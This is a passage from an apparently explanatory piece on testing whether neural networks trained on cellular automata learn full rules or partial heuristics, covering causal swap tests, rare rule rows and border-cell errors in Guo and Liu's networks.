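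A network may fail these tests because the experimenter chose the wrong unit, so failure doesn't prove that the network is a bag of heuristics. A causal model made of the partial rules would be stronger evidence if it predicted the outcome of every swap. For the three-detector network, such a model predicts all 64 outputs for any choice of detectors.

### Rows that hardly ever occur

A collection of partial rules can leave out a rare case with little effect on accuracy. In Guo and Liu's main test, a network sees eight frames of an automaton with an unfamiliar rule and has to predict the next eight, which contain 512 cells. A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but got all 512 right in only 18.9% of cases. Even if a network were right on 99.9% of cells and its errors were independent, about two in five of its 512-cell predictions would contain a mistake.

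The automata's rules have 18 rows, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. An improved convolutional network, which compares neighbouring frames, made between 99.5% and 100% of its predictions without error in three training runs. In every run with less than perfect accuracy, the network had not learned a detector for one of the two rarest rows, each of which covers about 0.2% of cells. More training and larger networks didn't fix this.

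Swaps on randomly chosen cells would miss such a failure just as easily, so the earlier advice to list the rows applies here too. The 18 rows give only 324 ordered pairs.

Errors can also depend on where a cell is. One of Guo and Liu's transformers encoded only the distance between two cells in the written-out sequence, which is misleading where the grid wraps around from one edge to the other. It completed 39.1% of the Game of Life predictions, and about 95% of its single-step errors were on the 28 border cells, which make up less than half of the grid. Encoding rows and columns separately raised the completion rate to 100%. Since a network may not apply a local rule the same way at every cell, the experimenter should run the full list of pairs at the border as well as in the middle.
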